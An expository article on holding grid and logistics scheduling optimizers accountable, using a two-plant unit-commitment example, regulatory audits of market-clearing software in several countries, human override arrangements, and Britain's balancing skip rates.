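# Accountability for opaque learned optimizers in logistics and critical infrastructure scheduling

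## What scheduling software decides, and what accountability for it means

Optimization software now works out much of the detail in the schedules that power grids, railways, airlines and delivery fleets run on. These programs, called solvers or optimizers, search for the schedule that best meets a stated goal within stated limits. A classical solver uses a search method written by people, while a learned solver makes some or all of its choices with a model trained on data or by trial and error. Either kind can determine which power plant earns money tomorrow or which train waits outside a station, and the people affected usually cannot inspect the solver.

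### What goes in and what comes out

A solver takes a formulation, which is a written mathematical statement of the goal and the limits the schedule must obey, and data such as costs, capacities, forecasts and the current state of the equipment. It returns a schedule, which is feasible if it breaks none of the stated limits. The schedule might assign a railway's trains to tracks over the next few hours, or a ride-hailing firm's drivers to waiting passengers over the next few seconds.

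The central problem on a power grid is unit commitment, which means deciding which power plants to switch on, and when, before deciding how much each produces. *Just-In-Time Learning for Operational Risk Assessment in Power Grids* (2022) describes the routine at the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid and the electricity market in much of the central United States. Between 10am and 1pm on the day before, a solver uses bids from buyers and sellers of power to decide whether each generator will be on or off. A follow-up run adds current forecasts of demand and renewable output, and may switch on more plants. On the day, another run every 15 minutes covers the next three hours, and a separate calculation every five minutes sets the output of each running plant.

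Bad data can produce a wrong result even when the solver works correctly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the operator of most of the Texas grid, traces most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to wrong inputs. Some of these errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

### Two plants, one hour

The smallest useful case of unit commitment has two plants. Demand is 100 megawatts (MW) for one hour, so the plants must deliver 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) between them. Plant A costs 1,000 dollars to start and 20 dollars per MWh to run. Plant B costs 800 dollars to start and 22.10 dollars per MWh to run. Each can produce up to 150 MW.

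Let *u* be 1 if a plant is on and 0 if it is off, and let *p* be its output in MW. The formulation is then:

- Minimize 1,000*u*(A) + 800*u*(B) + 20*p*(A) + 22.10*p*(B)
- subject to *p*(A) + *p*(B) = 100
- and, for each plant, 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 150*u*, which stops a plant that is off from producing anything.

There are only four on/off combinations to compare.

| Plants on | Cheapest output | Total cost |
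|---|---|---|
| Neither | None; demand goes unmet | Not feasible |
| A only | A produces 100 MW | 3,000 dollars |
| B only | B produces 100 MW | 3,010 dollars |
| Both | A produces 100 MW, B idles | 3,800 dollars |

Plant A should run. The margin is 10 dollars, about a third of one percent, but A's owner gets all of the business.

Anyone can check that table in a minute, but real problems are much larger. *A Configuration Based Pumped Storage Hydro Model in MISO Day-Ahead Market* (2020) uses a MISO case with 1,085 generators. For a single hour, they allow 2 to the power of 1,085 on/off combinations, a number with 327 digits. A classical solver rules out huge groups of combinations without examining each one, but it may still run out of time. MISO gave its day-ahead solver 1,200 seconds and accepted a schedule whose optimality gap, meaning its distance from a proven lower bound on cost, was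 under 1 percent. A schedule that ran plant B would also have met that standard.

Time pressure is the main reason for using learned methods. Unit commitment is an NP-hard problem, so no known method solves every case quickly (Tang, 2026, *Operations Research Meets AI*). A standard solver needs about 100 seconds to produce a 72-hour schedule for even a small test system. Researchers hope machine learning can find a near-optimal schedule in about one second.

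### Who is involved

A vendor writes and licenses the solver. An operating company, such as the grid operator, supplies the formulation and the data and acts on the result. Inside the company, a planner prepares schedules hours to months ahead, and a dispatcher runs the system in real time and can act on, change or reject a schedule. An override is any departure by the planner or dispatcher from what the solver proposed. A regulator sets rules for the company and can investigate it. The schedules also affect plant B's owner, the customers who pay for the power and, on other networks, passengers and drivers. These people and firms may have no contract with the vendor and may not know which solver the company uses.

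The time a dispatcher has to decide varies a good deal. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) describes a "last time to decide" in grid control rooms, the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 15 to work, the dispatcher has five minutes. Railway controllers face similar limits after an accident, though they may have a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction. Responsibility can also be spread across organizations. A grid problem may involve field crews, market participants and neighboring operators, so operating rules name a lead operator in advance.

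### Three ways to be opaque

People call scheduling software a "black box" for at least three different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The simplest reason scheduling software can be opaque is that the vendor knows how it works and will not show anyone else. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) observes that outside suppliers of data-driven systems turn away independent auditors, citing trade secrecy. Classical solvers can be just as closed, since several leading packages are commercial. A court order or contract clause could in principle remove this kind of opacity.

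Size is a separate obstacle. Even if the grid operator published the code, the formulation and the day's data, Plant B's owner could not follow the calculation for 1,085 generators as they could the two-plant table. In the larger schedule, a plant may sit idle because of a limit on a transmission line hundreds of miles away. This happens with classical solvers too. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (2025), a supply-chain case study, reports that classical methods produce schedules that are provably optimal or nearly so but hard to explain to the managers who must rely on them.

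A learned solver is also hard to explain because nobody wrote its method. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs score well, so no line of code records a decision that A should run, and publishing the numbers would not reveal one. ERCOT says it has been slow to adopt machine learning partly because such models are difficult to interpret and explain. A secret, learned solver for a large grid is opaque in all of these ways.

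### Three types of learned solver

Here, "learned optimizer" means only a learned scheduling solver. In machine learning, the phrase can also mean a trained rule for adjusting a neural network during training, or a trained model that has learned to run its own search in pursuit of some goal. Learned solvers differ in how much of the work the model does.

**Some scheduling software uses a learned model to guide a classical solver.** In the two-plant case, a model trained on past days might suggest that A will be on, and the solver would start its search there. If the suggestion is only a starting point, a bad one wastes time. If the model is allowed to fix A's status, the solver never considers the alternative, and a bad suggestion ends up in the schedule. MIPLearn, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, is an example of this type of software. Argonne's *A General Framework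 for AI-Accelerated Power Systems Optimization* describes how it finds patterns in problems already solved and uses them to speed up commercial packages such as CPLEX and Gurobi. Argonne's *artificial intelligence for improved grid operations and planning* reports that the laboratory's learned approach solves unit commitment about 12 times faster than conventional methods, and that an early version did well in tests at MISO, which took place before 2025.

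The clearest recent use is in ride-hailing. *GenMatch* (2026) compares its method with a production system that feeds predictions about each possible pairing of order and driver into a separate matching step. This arrangement seems to be typical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that production systems limit reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward) to a narrow job, such as estimating the long-run values used in a matching step, and keep the existing optimizer around it.

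A **solution proxy** is a model that outputs the schedule directly. It takes in the demand and the costs of the two plants and produces "A on, 100 MW" in one step, without comparing 3,000 dollars with 3,010. The model has seen many solved cases, or has had its outputs scored in training, and it gives the answer that fits the pattern. *GenMatch*, for example, assigns drivers to orders itself. The paper reports improvements over the production system in every city tested, based on A/B tests that sent some live traffic to the new system and the rest to the old. Supplying GenMatch's predictions to the old pipeline also helped, but less than letting the model make the assignments. These results are good evidence of a serious trial, but they don't show that GenMatch went into permanent service.

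Proxies are attractive for power grids because they allow many more "what if" runs. *Optimization Learning* (2025) considers a dashboard that would estimate the next day's risks by simulating thousands of scenarios. Each scenario needs 288 optimizations, one for every five minutes of the day. A classical solver takes about 15 minutes to run all 288, and a proxy takes about 5 seconds. A proxy used this way informs the dispatcher but does not switch any plant on.

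**A policy trained by reinforcement learning that acts step by step.** A policy is a learned rule for choosing the next action from the current situation. After practicing on thousands of simulated days in which high costs lowered its score, it might start A at six in the morning, check demand again at seven and then decide about B. There may therefore be no complete schedule to inspect beforehand. *AINETUS*, a presentation by Bessa from early 2026, describes a set of assistants for grid control rooms that includes several such policies. By then, AI4REALNET, the European research project behind them, had tested the components and planned to integrate them in April 2026 on a virtual machine at RTE, the French transmission operator, which suggests a test installation rather than live control.

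So there is clear evidence of routine use only for the guiding type, and it comes from matching drivers with passengers rather than from power plants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that many papers described as "real-world" report only results from simulators or replayed past data. In 2025, ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads, and was developing a tool to catch pricing anomalies, but it listed faster real-time optimization only as a possible future use.

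The types can overlap. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (2026) describes a delivery system in which reinforcement learning adjusts the weights the dispatch software gives its competing goals. The learned part never assigns an order, but it changes what counts as a good assignment. In the two-plant case, raising the weight on start-up costs by a tenth gives A a score of 3,100 and B a score of 3,090, so B becomes the better choice even though neither plant's costs have changed.

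A solver labeled "AI" is also not necessarily learned. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. But it describes the tool as searching for varied options under several goals at once, which could be an entirely classical method. Whether a solver meets the legal definition of an AI system is a separate question.

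### What it means to be accountable

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The word is often used loosely to praise good management, and Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough that one could check whether accountability was present. A forum might be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity, and they must be possible but need not follow in every case.

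In the two-plant example, the grid operator meets the definition once it must justify the schedule to, say, a regulator that can question its account and order a remedy. Posting its cost table on a website would be transparency, which may help plant B's owner but doesn't oblige anyone to answer the owner's questions. Consulting plant owners before adopting a new solver would be participation, which Bovens also separates from accountability because accountability looks back at conduct.

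Bovens was writing about European public institutions, where the actor is an official or an organization. Software does not fit that role, because it cannot owe anyone a justification and a fine does not affect it. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms", which they say draws attention away from the developers, owners and operators. They use Bovens's definition to ask of any arrangement who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For scheduling software, the answers can differ within one company. A dispatcher may answer to a supervisor for an override, while the company answers to the regulator for the rule that allowed it.

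These questions are harder to answer when a computer is involved, as the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified four barriers to accountability, and later worked with Cooper and colleagues to update them for machine learning. Suppose the operator runs plant B in the hour when A was cheaper, and A's owner complains.

- **Many hands.** The vendor points to the operator's data, the planner to the vendor's code and the dispatcher to the planner. So many people contributed that it is hard to find one who is at fault. A learned solver adds those who chose the training data, picked the model, trained it and monitored it afterwards, and some of them may work for firms that the operator has never dealt with.
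- **"Bugs".** The vendor replies that all software has faults. Nissenbaum's complaint was that this treats errors as a kind of weather, for which no one answers. The excuse is more plausible for a learned solver, because a statistical model really will be wrong some of the time.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** The operator says that the system chose B. This names a cause and leaves out the people who bought the system, set its tolerance and relied on it. Cooper and colleagues add that a mathematical guarantee can serve the same purpose: if the solver stays within its promised margin of error, the company can treat each individual error as nobody's doing, although people chose the margin.
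- **Ownership without liability.** The vendor keeps its rights over the software, and the license disclaims responsibility for what the software does. Cooper and colleagues describe a related move in which the manufacturer blames the human user. In a control room, that would be the dispatcher who accepted the schedule.

A classical solver can run into all four of these barriers, which Nissenbaum described when most software consisted of rules that people had written. Learning worsens the first two in particular, because it brings in more contributors and makes error look normal.

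### Five views of what to require

There are five main views on how to make scheduling software accountable. The first is that independent examiners should audit it against published rules. The second is that a person should stay in command, with the power to change or reject any schedule. The third is that the company should have to explain each schedule in terms that the people affected can understand. Some critics of black boxes go further and hold the fourth view, that companies should be allowed to use only solvers that people can read. The fifth is that the organization should be free to choose any software but be held responsible for the results.

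## The case for auditing the software against published rules

In several electricity markets, the operator already publishes the formulation, and an independent auditor tests whether the software follows it. Nobody outside the vendor has to understand how the solver searches.

The two-plant example shows why that could be enough, since the formulation and the data are all anyone needs to check the answer. If the solver gets that case right, along with a few hundred others chosen to expose mistakes, we have good reason to trust it, whatever its method. Auditing also avoids some of the opacity described earlier. A vendor can keep its code secret because the auditor mainly needs the inputs, the outputs and the formulation. An auditor can handle a very large problem by testing one feature at a time on small cases.

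All of the audits below concern classical solvers, so they are not evidence that the same approach works for learned ones.

### From published rules to a certified version

Western Australia's market rules set out most of the audit cycle. Robinson and Duffy (2014), in *Final report*, an audit by the firm PA Consulting, quote the main rule. It requires the market operator to:

- record which software version produced each set of results, and what changed between versions and why
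- keep each version in a state where its results can be reproduced for at least a year
- test new versions
- use only versions that an independent auditor has certified as complying with the market rules
- make vendors supply enough documentation for an audit.

The rules have to be published first, since an auditor needs something to test the software against. In Ontario, the formulation is part of the market rules. The Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), which runs the province's grid and electricity market, wrote the designs of three new scheduling engines into draft rules and asked companies in the market to review them (IESO, 2022). The rules for the day-ahead engine alone fill about 175 pages with definitions and equations. Plant B's owner could read them, but would probably need to hire a specialist.

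The next step is certification, an independent finding that a given software version does what its formulation specifies. Turner and Matson (2007), in *Test and certification of the Wholesale Electricity Market Software*, describe two ways to test this for Western Australia's first market software. One was to check that the results made sense given the formulation, for instance that the right limits were constraining the schedule and that the results changed as expected when an input changed. The other was to build a spreadsheet model of the same case and compare the results. In both, they switched off as many other features as possible so that a wrong result would point to the feature under test.

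The auditors found a pricing error in one of their tests. In an unusual auction, the software set the price from the sellers' offers when the rules called for the buyers' bids. ABB, the vendor, fixed the error, and the auditors retested the software in a variety of scenarios. The error had never affected a real result because the situation had never come up, so replaying past market data would have missed it, which is a good reason to invent test cases.

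Ireland's certification, completed the same year, covered unit commitment itself. In *UUC Software Version 1.3.7 Certificate*, Ring and Mullane (2007) tested ABB's software for the new electricity market in the Republic of Ireland and Northern Ireland, as part of a program run by the two grid operators, EirGrid and SONI. They checked whether ABB's formulation followed the market's trading code, and then whether the software followed the formulation.

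Ring and Mullane developed more than 170 tests on an invented power system with far fewer generators than the real one. Some tests left out on/off decisions, to check the price calculations. Others included only a few, so that a person could see what the answer should be. The last group combined everything and was harder to analyze in detail. The testers saved the cases so that others could rerun them on later versions.

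The auditors found no high-impact problems and one of medium impact. The software recorded prices to seven significant figures, so above 9,999.99 euros it could not register the tiny amounts it added to break ties between bids.

Ring and Mullane also made observations that bear on what a certificate is worth. The software's recommended search method was Lagrangian relaxation, which puts a price on shared limits, such as total demand, so that it can schedule each plant separately. They reported that this method can fail to find a feasible schedule when one exists, even with only two generators. The results also depended on two settings in a later step that repairs the schedule. In one test with both settings at zero, the start-up cost at which a plant first came on was wrong by several thousand euros. With ABB's recommended settings, the error was less than one euro.

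The certificate therefore covered the software only with specified settings, and only in version 1.3.7 or later versions in which the relevant functions and code had not changed. It would also expire if a change to the trading code put the software out of compliance. Within those conditions, Ring and Mullane found the software "substantially in compliance" with its formulation.

### Keeping a certificate up to date

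Market software changes often, so an auditor has to decide which changes need a new certificate. PA Consulting Group issued its *Certification of WEMS software version 3.1.42* for Western Australia's main market system on June 30, 2012. New markets for balancing supply and demand opened the next day, according to *Compliance and audit*, a page from AEMO, the state's current market operator. Versions 3.1.43 and 3.1.44 went into service over the following audit periods, and each needed its own certification.

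Western Australia's rules define a "version" as the initial software or any change that could have a material effect on prices or quantities, so a new formula needs a certificate but a new screen layout doesn't. PA Consulting ran its full set of tests in the first two audit years. From 2008–09, it reviewed the list of changes and tested only those that might matter. Robinson and Duffy considered this approach cost-effective while changes were small, but warned that it "becomes less meaningful as time goes on" and after major changes.

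The audit covering August 2013 to July 2014 shows what a normal year looks like. The operator released 18 updates, nine of which changed calculations that affected the market. PA Consulting certified eight of the nine before release. The operator put the ninth into service without a certificate, though later checks showed that its calculations were correct. The auditors also found a late test and a rule change that the software still did not reflect. Staff were doing the calculation by hand for the one facility affected by that rule. When the auditors asked the operator to reproduce an old result, it did so exactly.

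This auditing arrangement was not fully independent. PA Consulting generally specified the tests, but the operator's staff ran them and sent back the results. The rules required vendors to document their software for auditors, but the firm accepted limited documentation because the vendors insisted on confidentiality.

The Economic Regulation Authority's latest *Report to the Minister for Energy* (2026) includes an assurance report by the accounting firm PwC for the year to June 2025, in which the work was divided differently. PwC checked how the operator, now the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), obtained certificates from other firms. It did not rerun or certify the dispatch engine, and it accepted no responsibility for those firms' work. To find out whether the engine is right, an outsider would have to look at the certificates themselves.

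The report lists 31 new breaches of the electricity market rules, 28 of them rated low risk and three medium. Most had nothing to do with the solver, but some bear directly on the audit cycle:

- AEMO's published formulation of the dispatch algorithm did not reflect the current rules.
- The certification of one software system did not cover all that it should have.
- When no schedule can meet every limit, the dispatch engine relaxes some of them, and AEMO must publish which. It had published 4 of 42 types, having restricted what it recorded to save storage space.

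A year earlier, PwC had found that one module of the dispatch engine had no certificate of its own and that AEMO had no framework for deciding when the module needed one. AEMO has since written a framework.

The regulator reported no harm to the market from the alleged breaches it assessed that year, and AEMO had already corrected some of the failures. The outdated formulation still seems the most serious of them in principle, because an auditor or plant owner who tests software against it may report false errors or miss real ones.

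Western Australia's system has one advantage over purely technical testing, which is that it gives the operator what Bovens calls a forum to answer to. The operator chooses and pays the auditor, but the Economic Regulation Authority must report on the operator's compliance to the energy minister every year, with the audit attached, and it can investigate breaches. PwC qualified its conclusion for the second year running because of weak control over who could access AEMO's computer systems, and both the minister and the public can read that conclusion.

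### What repeated reviews found in Ontario

Ontario's electricity system operator, IESO, has had its older scheduling software reviewed about every two years. IESO (2016) announced the sixth review of its dispatch software and the first of its day-ahead engine. For these reviews, PwC watched the control room, ran automated tests, reran saved cases and compared the software's data with what IESO had published. It found no sign that the software departed from the rules, but several formulas in the rules needed clarifying. IESO (2018) reported that the seventh review found nothing material, and IESO (2022) reported the same for the ninth.

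A series of clean reviews could mean that the software is very good or that the tests are easy to pass. PwC's work on the replacement engines is more informative because this time it found errors.

PwC's *MRP DAM Engine Pre-Implementation Review* (2024) describes tests of the new day-ahead engine before it went into service. PwC used a test run from October 6, 2023, that covered about 400 generators and other resources. For each of the 24 hours, it calculated what the rules required and compared that with the engine's output. Automated tests checked, for example, that plants stayed within their limits and changed output no faster than they were able to, and that total supply and demand balanced. For conditions that did not appear in the data, PwC worked with IESO staff to change an input, rerun the engine and check whether the result changed as the rules required.

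The engine passed every test of operating limits, but PwC found three sets of errors elsewhere. The first concerned the costs of plants that take a long time to start. The engine left start-up costs out of one group of calculations and wrongly included a running cost in another. In a version of the two-plant example without start-up costs, running plant A alone scores the same 2,000 dollars as running it with plant B idling beside it, so the solver would have no reason to leave plant B off.

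The other errors were in the engine's tests for market power. When a plant faces little competition, the engine tests whether the plant's offer is too far above a reference level, and then whether the offer raises the market price too much. If the offer fails both tests, the engine can substitute a lower one. PwC found that two resources had wrongly passed or failed the first test, and that five had wrongly passed or failed the second. IESO traced the errors in the second test to a wrong mathematical sign.

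These findings are probably the best evidence for auditing. The schedule broke no operating limit, so a dispatcher would have had little reason to suspect it, yet PwC said the market-power errors could have changed prices and which plants ran. The follow-up was weaker, because PwC retested the start-up cost fix on a sample of resources but relied on IESO's assurance that the market-power fixes worked. PwC's *MRP PD & RT Engine Review* (2024), which covers the two engines that run closer to real time, also reports a wrong sign in a market-power check, and PwC did not retest that fix either.

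IESO launched the new market on May 1, 2025, and more errors emerged afterwards. In August, IESO (2025) reported that a calculation error had affected charges across much of the market, although the main energy payments were correct. In November, IESO (2025) explained why published demand figures had been jumping by hundreds of megawatts for a few five-minute intervals at a time. IESO (2026) listed a fault that had, since mid-February, affected published prices for operating reserve, which is capacity kept ready in case of trouble, but the schedules were correct.

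It would be unfair to blame PwC for all of these, because the August error was in the billing that follows scheduling and the reserve price fault appeared more than nine months after launch. But a company that paid the wrong charge would not care much whether the error was inside the solver or next to it. A useful audit program has to cover the surrounding calculations too, and continue after launch. According to Govly's *Third-Party Audit Services for IESO Electricity Pricing Algorithms* (2026), a copy of a tender notice, IESO sought bids in April 2026 for a 12-month audit of all three new engines. If the work runs for the full term, it will finish about two years after the market opened.

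### New Zealand's second copy

New Zealand's regulator, the Electricity Authority, has gone further and keeps its own working version of the dispatch software. The system operator, Transpower, owns the original, SPD (for "scheduling, pricing and dispatch"). The regulator built its version, vSPD, from the same published formulation. This is replication, which means rebuilding a solver independently and comparing its results with the original's on the same inputs.

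A copy is only useful if it matches the original, so the regulator has the copy audited as well. PA Consulting Group's *Certification of vSPD version 1.4* (2014) tested the copy against version 9.0 of the formulation. By the time of Robinson Bowmaker Paul's *Opinion with respect to audit of the vectorised Scheduling, Pricing and Dispatch* (2019), the formulation was at version 11.2 and the copy was at version 3.0.4.

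For the 2019 audit, the consultants gave the regulator test cases containing inputs and the original software's outputs. The regulator converted the cases into a form that vSPD could use, ran them and sent back the results. The consultants then checked that the regulator had run the right tests and that its results were equivalent to the original outputs. They used the same method to compare the part of vSPD that calculates money connected with financial transmission rights with separate software, iHedge. All the tests passed.

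Two schedules can be equivalent without being identical. If two plants offer power at the same price and the grid needs only one, SPD might select one and vSPD the other, and both schedules would be correct. Several test cases had more than one best answer like this. A simple comparison of the two files would have reported an error in those cases. Robinson Bowmaker Paul instead examined the inputs and outputs to confirm that vSPD's answer was as good as SPD's.

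People outside the regulator can also use the copy. The Electricity Authority publishes each day's input files, and vSPD outputs the resulting generation, prices, power flows and reserves. A power company that doubts a price can therefore rerun the day, or change one offer and see how much difference that would have made. This takes some expertise and software that can handle the files, which are in the format of GAMS, a commercial modeling package. Still, a working copy offers much more than a certificate about a set of test cases, because people can use it to examine the particular hour they care about.

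Replication also has limits. If the formulation contains a mistake, both programs should reproduce it. Comparing the programs is best at finding coding errors, but it may miss those if both teams misread the same passage. The 2019 audit also left out several functions, including a new treatment of wind and other intermittent generation from the next version of the formulation, and the steps that remove bad prices after the main calculation.

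Copies also need maintenance. The Electricity Authority says the auditors who check SPD after each change to its formulation also audit vSPD regularly. In July 2024, however, the Authority's website still listed August 2019 as the latest audit of vSPD, although New Zealand had switched to real-time pricing since then. vSPD may well have been accurate, but the published certificate covered the market as it was before that switch.

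### What the auditors do not promise

Auditors generally take the rules as given. In Western Australia, Turner and Matson tested a generating-capacity auction that received no valid offers, and the software set a price of zero. If the operator had held no auction, the rules would have produced a price equal to 85 percent of the maximum. The difference is strange, but the software passed because the rules were ambiguous. The auditors recommended changing the rules.

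Ireland's trading code had worse problems. Ring and Mullane found that it both allowed and forbade the market operator to modify data, and that it gave plainly wrong text priority over correct equations. They could not certify software against contradictory instructions, so they treated it as complying wherever the trading code was incomplete or inconsistent. They documented the gaps, which is useful, but on those points the certificate does not show whether the software does what people intended.

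These audits also do not usually establish that the inputs are right. Turner and Matson did not verify meter data, and PwC did not check whether the data entering Ontario's day-ahead engine were complete and accurate. In Ireland, the testers loaded data directly into the software, bypassing the systems that normally receive and check it. This is a large gap, given that ERCOT blames wrong inputs for most of its pricing anomalies. The Economic Regulation Authority report gives an example from January 2025, when missing capacity figures for four trading days led AEMO to send wrong invoices to ten companies, with errors of up to 500,000 Australian dollars. Staff noticed the same day and sent corrected invoices the next day.

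Auditors also tend not to examine the search itself. Ring and Mullane had no adequate description of the solution methods in the Irish software, which included commercial solvers from other vendors, so they judged the methods only by their answers. They noted that most markets normally rely on such "black box" solvers. Their terms required them to check that a unit commitment schedule was feasible and to expect reasonable efficiency, but not to say whether the schedule was the best possible. An audit on those terms would not settle which of several near-equal schedules the solver ought to choose.

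Testing more cases would not fully solve another problem, which is that an auditor who works from the documentation will not think to test a feature it leaves out. The Irish testers found some undocumented problems by chance, when extreme data made the software fail to produce a solution. ABB dealt with these, but the testers warned that there could be others.

The auditors acknowledge the limits of their work. Ring and Mullane wrote that "it is never possible to make an absolute statement" that market software will perform as expected in every circumstance. Others express their caution through technical terms. "Reasonable" assurance is stronger than "limited" assurance, which means that the auditor did less work and noticed nothing seriously wrong. PA Consulting Group (2015) gave reasonable assurance on Western Australia's software changes and limited assurance on how the operator managed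 its software. In its report for 2024–25, PwC gave only limited assurance, which it described as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. For Ontario's new engines, PwC offered "no opinion, attestation, or other form of assurance", even though it had done detailed testing.

These terms affect who can rely on an audit. PwC prepared its Ontario reviews solely for IESO, and a third party who uses them has "no right of recourse" against the firm. Robinson Bowmaker Paul excluded liability to anyone except New Zealand's regulator, even for negligence. If an auditor missed a wrong sign and plant B's owner lost money as a result, the owner could cite the published report in a complaint to the operator or regulator, but would probably have no claim against the auditor.

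## The case for keeping a person in command

The second view is that software may propose a schedule, but a named dispatcher must decide whether to use it. An audit covers only the cases that someone thought to test, and a dispatcher also has to deal with the ones that nobody expected.

In the two-plant example, the solver picks plant A because it is 10 dollars cheaper. Suppose the dispatcher has just heard that A has a leaking valve, which is not in the solver's data. A dispatcher who can override the solver can start plant B instead, which costs 10 dollars more and may prevent a shortage. An auditor would have approved the solver's choice, since it followed its formulation with the data it had. Keeping a person in command also gives a supervisor or regulator someone to question afterwards.

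Organizations that run power grids, or build software for them, often describe AI as an aid to human operators who stay in command. In the European AI4REALNET project's approach, as Bessa puts it, "humans remain accountable" even as AI becomes "increasingly essential for decision support". Bessa's reasons for using AI are that existing physics-based tools, though robust, can be too slow for some real-time actions, and that operators already divide their attention among many screens. However, the project's aims include autonomous AI as well as AI-assisted human control.

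ERCOT likewise presents machine learning as support that would help operators make "more informed and faster decisions during critical moments". It expects that large language models could recommend emergency actions such as load shedding, or cutting off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. Load shedding is one of the most serious decisions a dispatcher can make, and ERCOT describes the software as only recommending it. ERCOT also hopes that automation will reduce manual errors, which is slightly at odds with relying on people to catch the software's errors. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, took a similar position in a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations.

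### What an override can look like

"The dispatcher decides" can describe several arrangements, which differ in what the dispatcher sees, how much time they have to decide, and what goes into the log.

Under the strictest arrangement, nothing happens until the dispatcher approves it. AI4REALNET's interface broadly follows this arrangement, showing the operator a live view of the network, warnings about risks, and suggestions that the operator can adopt. The operator has to act within the "last time to decide" described earlier, which was five minutes for the overloaded line. The interface also keeps a history of events for later analysis. For accountability, such a history should include the proposal as well as the decision, because a record that plant B started would not show that the solver had recommended plant A.

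The dispatcher could instead have a veto, so that the software acts unless someone stops it. This is less work, because the dispatcher can concentrate on alerts and unusual cases. However, the dispatcher can only intervene between the software's announcement and its action, which may be only seconds apart in a system that matches drivers with passengers. The log is also harder to interpret when there is no veto, because the dispatcher may have agreed or may have missed the announcement.

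A dispatcher can also set limits in advance and let the solver work within them. According to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*, Britain's grid operator planned to introduce a similar arrangement from April 2026, with engineers defining the limits on congested parts of the network and an optimizer choosing among the available plants and batteries. This gives people more time to think, but they have to anticipate what the solver will do. If the dispatcher responds to the leaking valve by limiting plant A to 80 MW, the solver will turn A off, because running B alone costs 3,010 dollars and running both costs 3,842. The log should record who set the limit, why, and when it expires.

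The last option is to switch the learned solver off and hand control to something simpler. The dispatcher mainly needs to know whether the software is still working properly, and AI4REALNET is developing a tool that tries to predict when one of its AI agents will fail. How long the switch takes depends on the fallback. MISO allowed its classical solver 20 minutes to produce a day-ahead schedule, so a dispatcher who switched to a similar solver would need a usable schedule in the meantime. A good log would record when and why the dispatcher switched, and what the learned solver would have done next.

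### Britain's skipped batteries

Britain has an unusually detailed public record of a control room passing over cheaper options. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) runs Great Britain's grid and, close to real time, pays plants and batteries to change their output through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. An offer is a price for supplying more power, and a bid is a price for supplying less or, for a battery, charging. The control room "skips" a usable offer or bid when it accepts a more expensive one instead.

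Battery owners have complained about this for years. Energy-Storage.News' *UK* (2023) reports a trade body's open letter that put the average skip rate for large batteries at 80 percent between November 2022 and May 2023. On its *Skip rates* page, the operator, NESO, accepts that the rates are too high and that its decisions have lacked transparency.

One possible cause is that a person needs longer to instruct many small batteries than a few large power stations. In December 2023, NESO introduced the Open Balancing Platform, which appears to be a classical solver and can send hundreds of instructions with one command. By early 2025, batteries were receiving more than 14 times as many instructions a day as in late 2023. An engineer still gives the command but can hardly weigh hundreds of instructions one by one. Dyke reports in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* that the control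 room took over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, more than four a minute.

### How NESO calculates the rate

The calculation compares what the control room did with the cheapest set of actions it could have taken:

1. For each five-minute period, list all the available bids and offers, keeping the two separate.
2. Remove those that the control room could not have used in time, such as plants that need more than half an hour's notice. Also remove actions taken for other reasons, such as relieving an overloaded line.
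3. Add up the energy that the control room accepted from what remains.
4. Put the usable options in order of price and mark the cheapest ones that would have provided the same amount of energy. These are "in merit".
5. Divide the in-merit energy that the control room did not take by the total it accepted.

NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) gives an example with 11 blocks of 1 MWh, numbered from cheapest to most expensive. The control room needs 5 MWh and accepts blocks 1, 2, 5, 6 and 9. The cheapest choice would have been blocks 1 to 5, so the control room skipped blocks 3 and 4. The skip rate is two out of five, or 40 percent.

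The answer depends heavily on what step 2 removes. Suppose block 3 comes from a plant that is already helping keep the grid's frequency steady, and the control room accepted one of the expensive blocks to get another plant ready to do the same. If step 2 removes both blocks, the control room has skipped one block out of four, and the rate falls to 25 percent.

Exclusions also change the skip rate in NESO's real data. Skipped energy is about 64 percent of accepted energy when every bid and offer is included, 40 percent after five rounds of exclusions, and about 37 percent after a sixth, which removes the frequency services. NESO's headline rate uses five rounds. Most of the exclusions seem reasonable, but a skip rate means little unless we know which ones it uses.

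### What the figures show

The headline rate fell from 43 percent in January 2025 to 32 percent in December and 30 percent in May 2026. It then rose to 35 percent in June and 39 percent in July, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026). The July rate was 38 percent for offers and 40 percent for bids. The average for January to June was 31 percent, one percentage point above the 30 percent target.

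July was still slightly better than a year earlier, and most technologies improved. Batteries did not:

| Technology | Skip rate, July 2025 | Skip rate, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 44% | 44% |
| Large gas plants (combined-cycle) | 38% | 26% |
| Pumped storage | 77% | 49% |
| Biomass | 37% | 17% |
| Wind | 43% | 20% |

Batteries' in-merit energy rose from 138 to 374 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and the part that the control room skipped rose from 61 to 166 GWh. The control room was using far more battery power but still skipping about the same share of the in-merit energy, roughly 44%.

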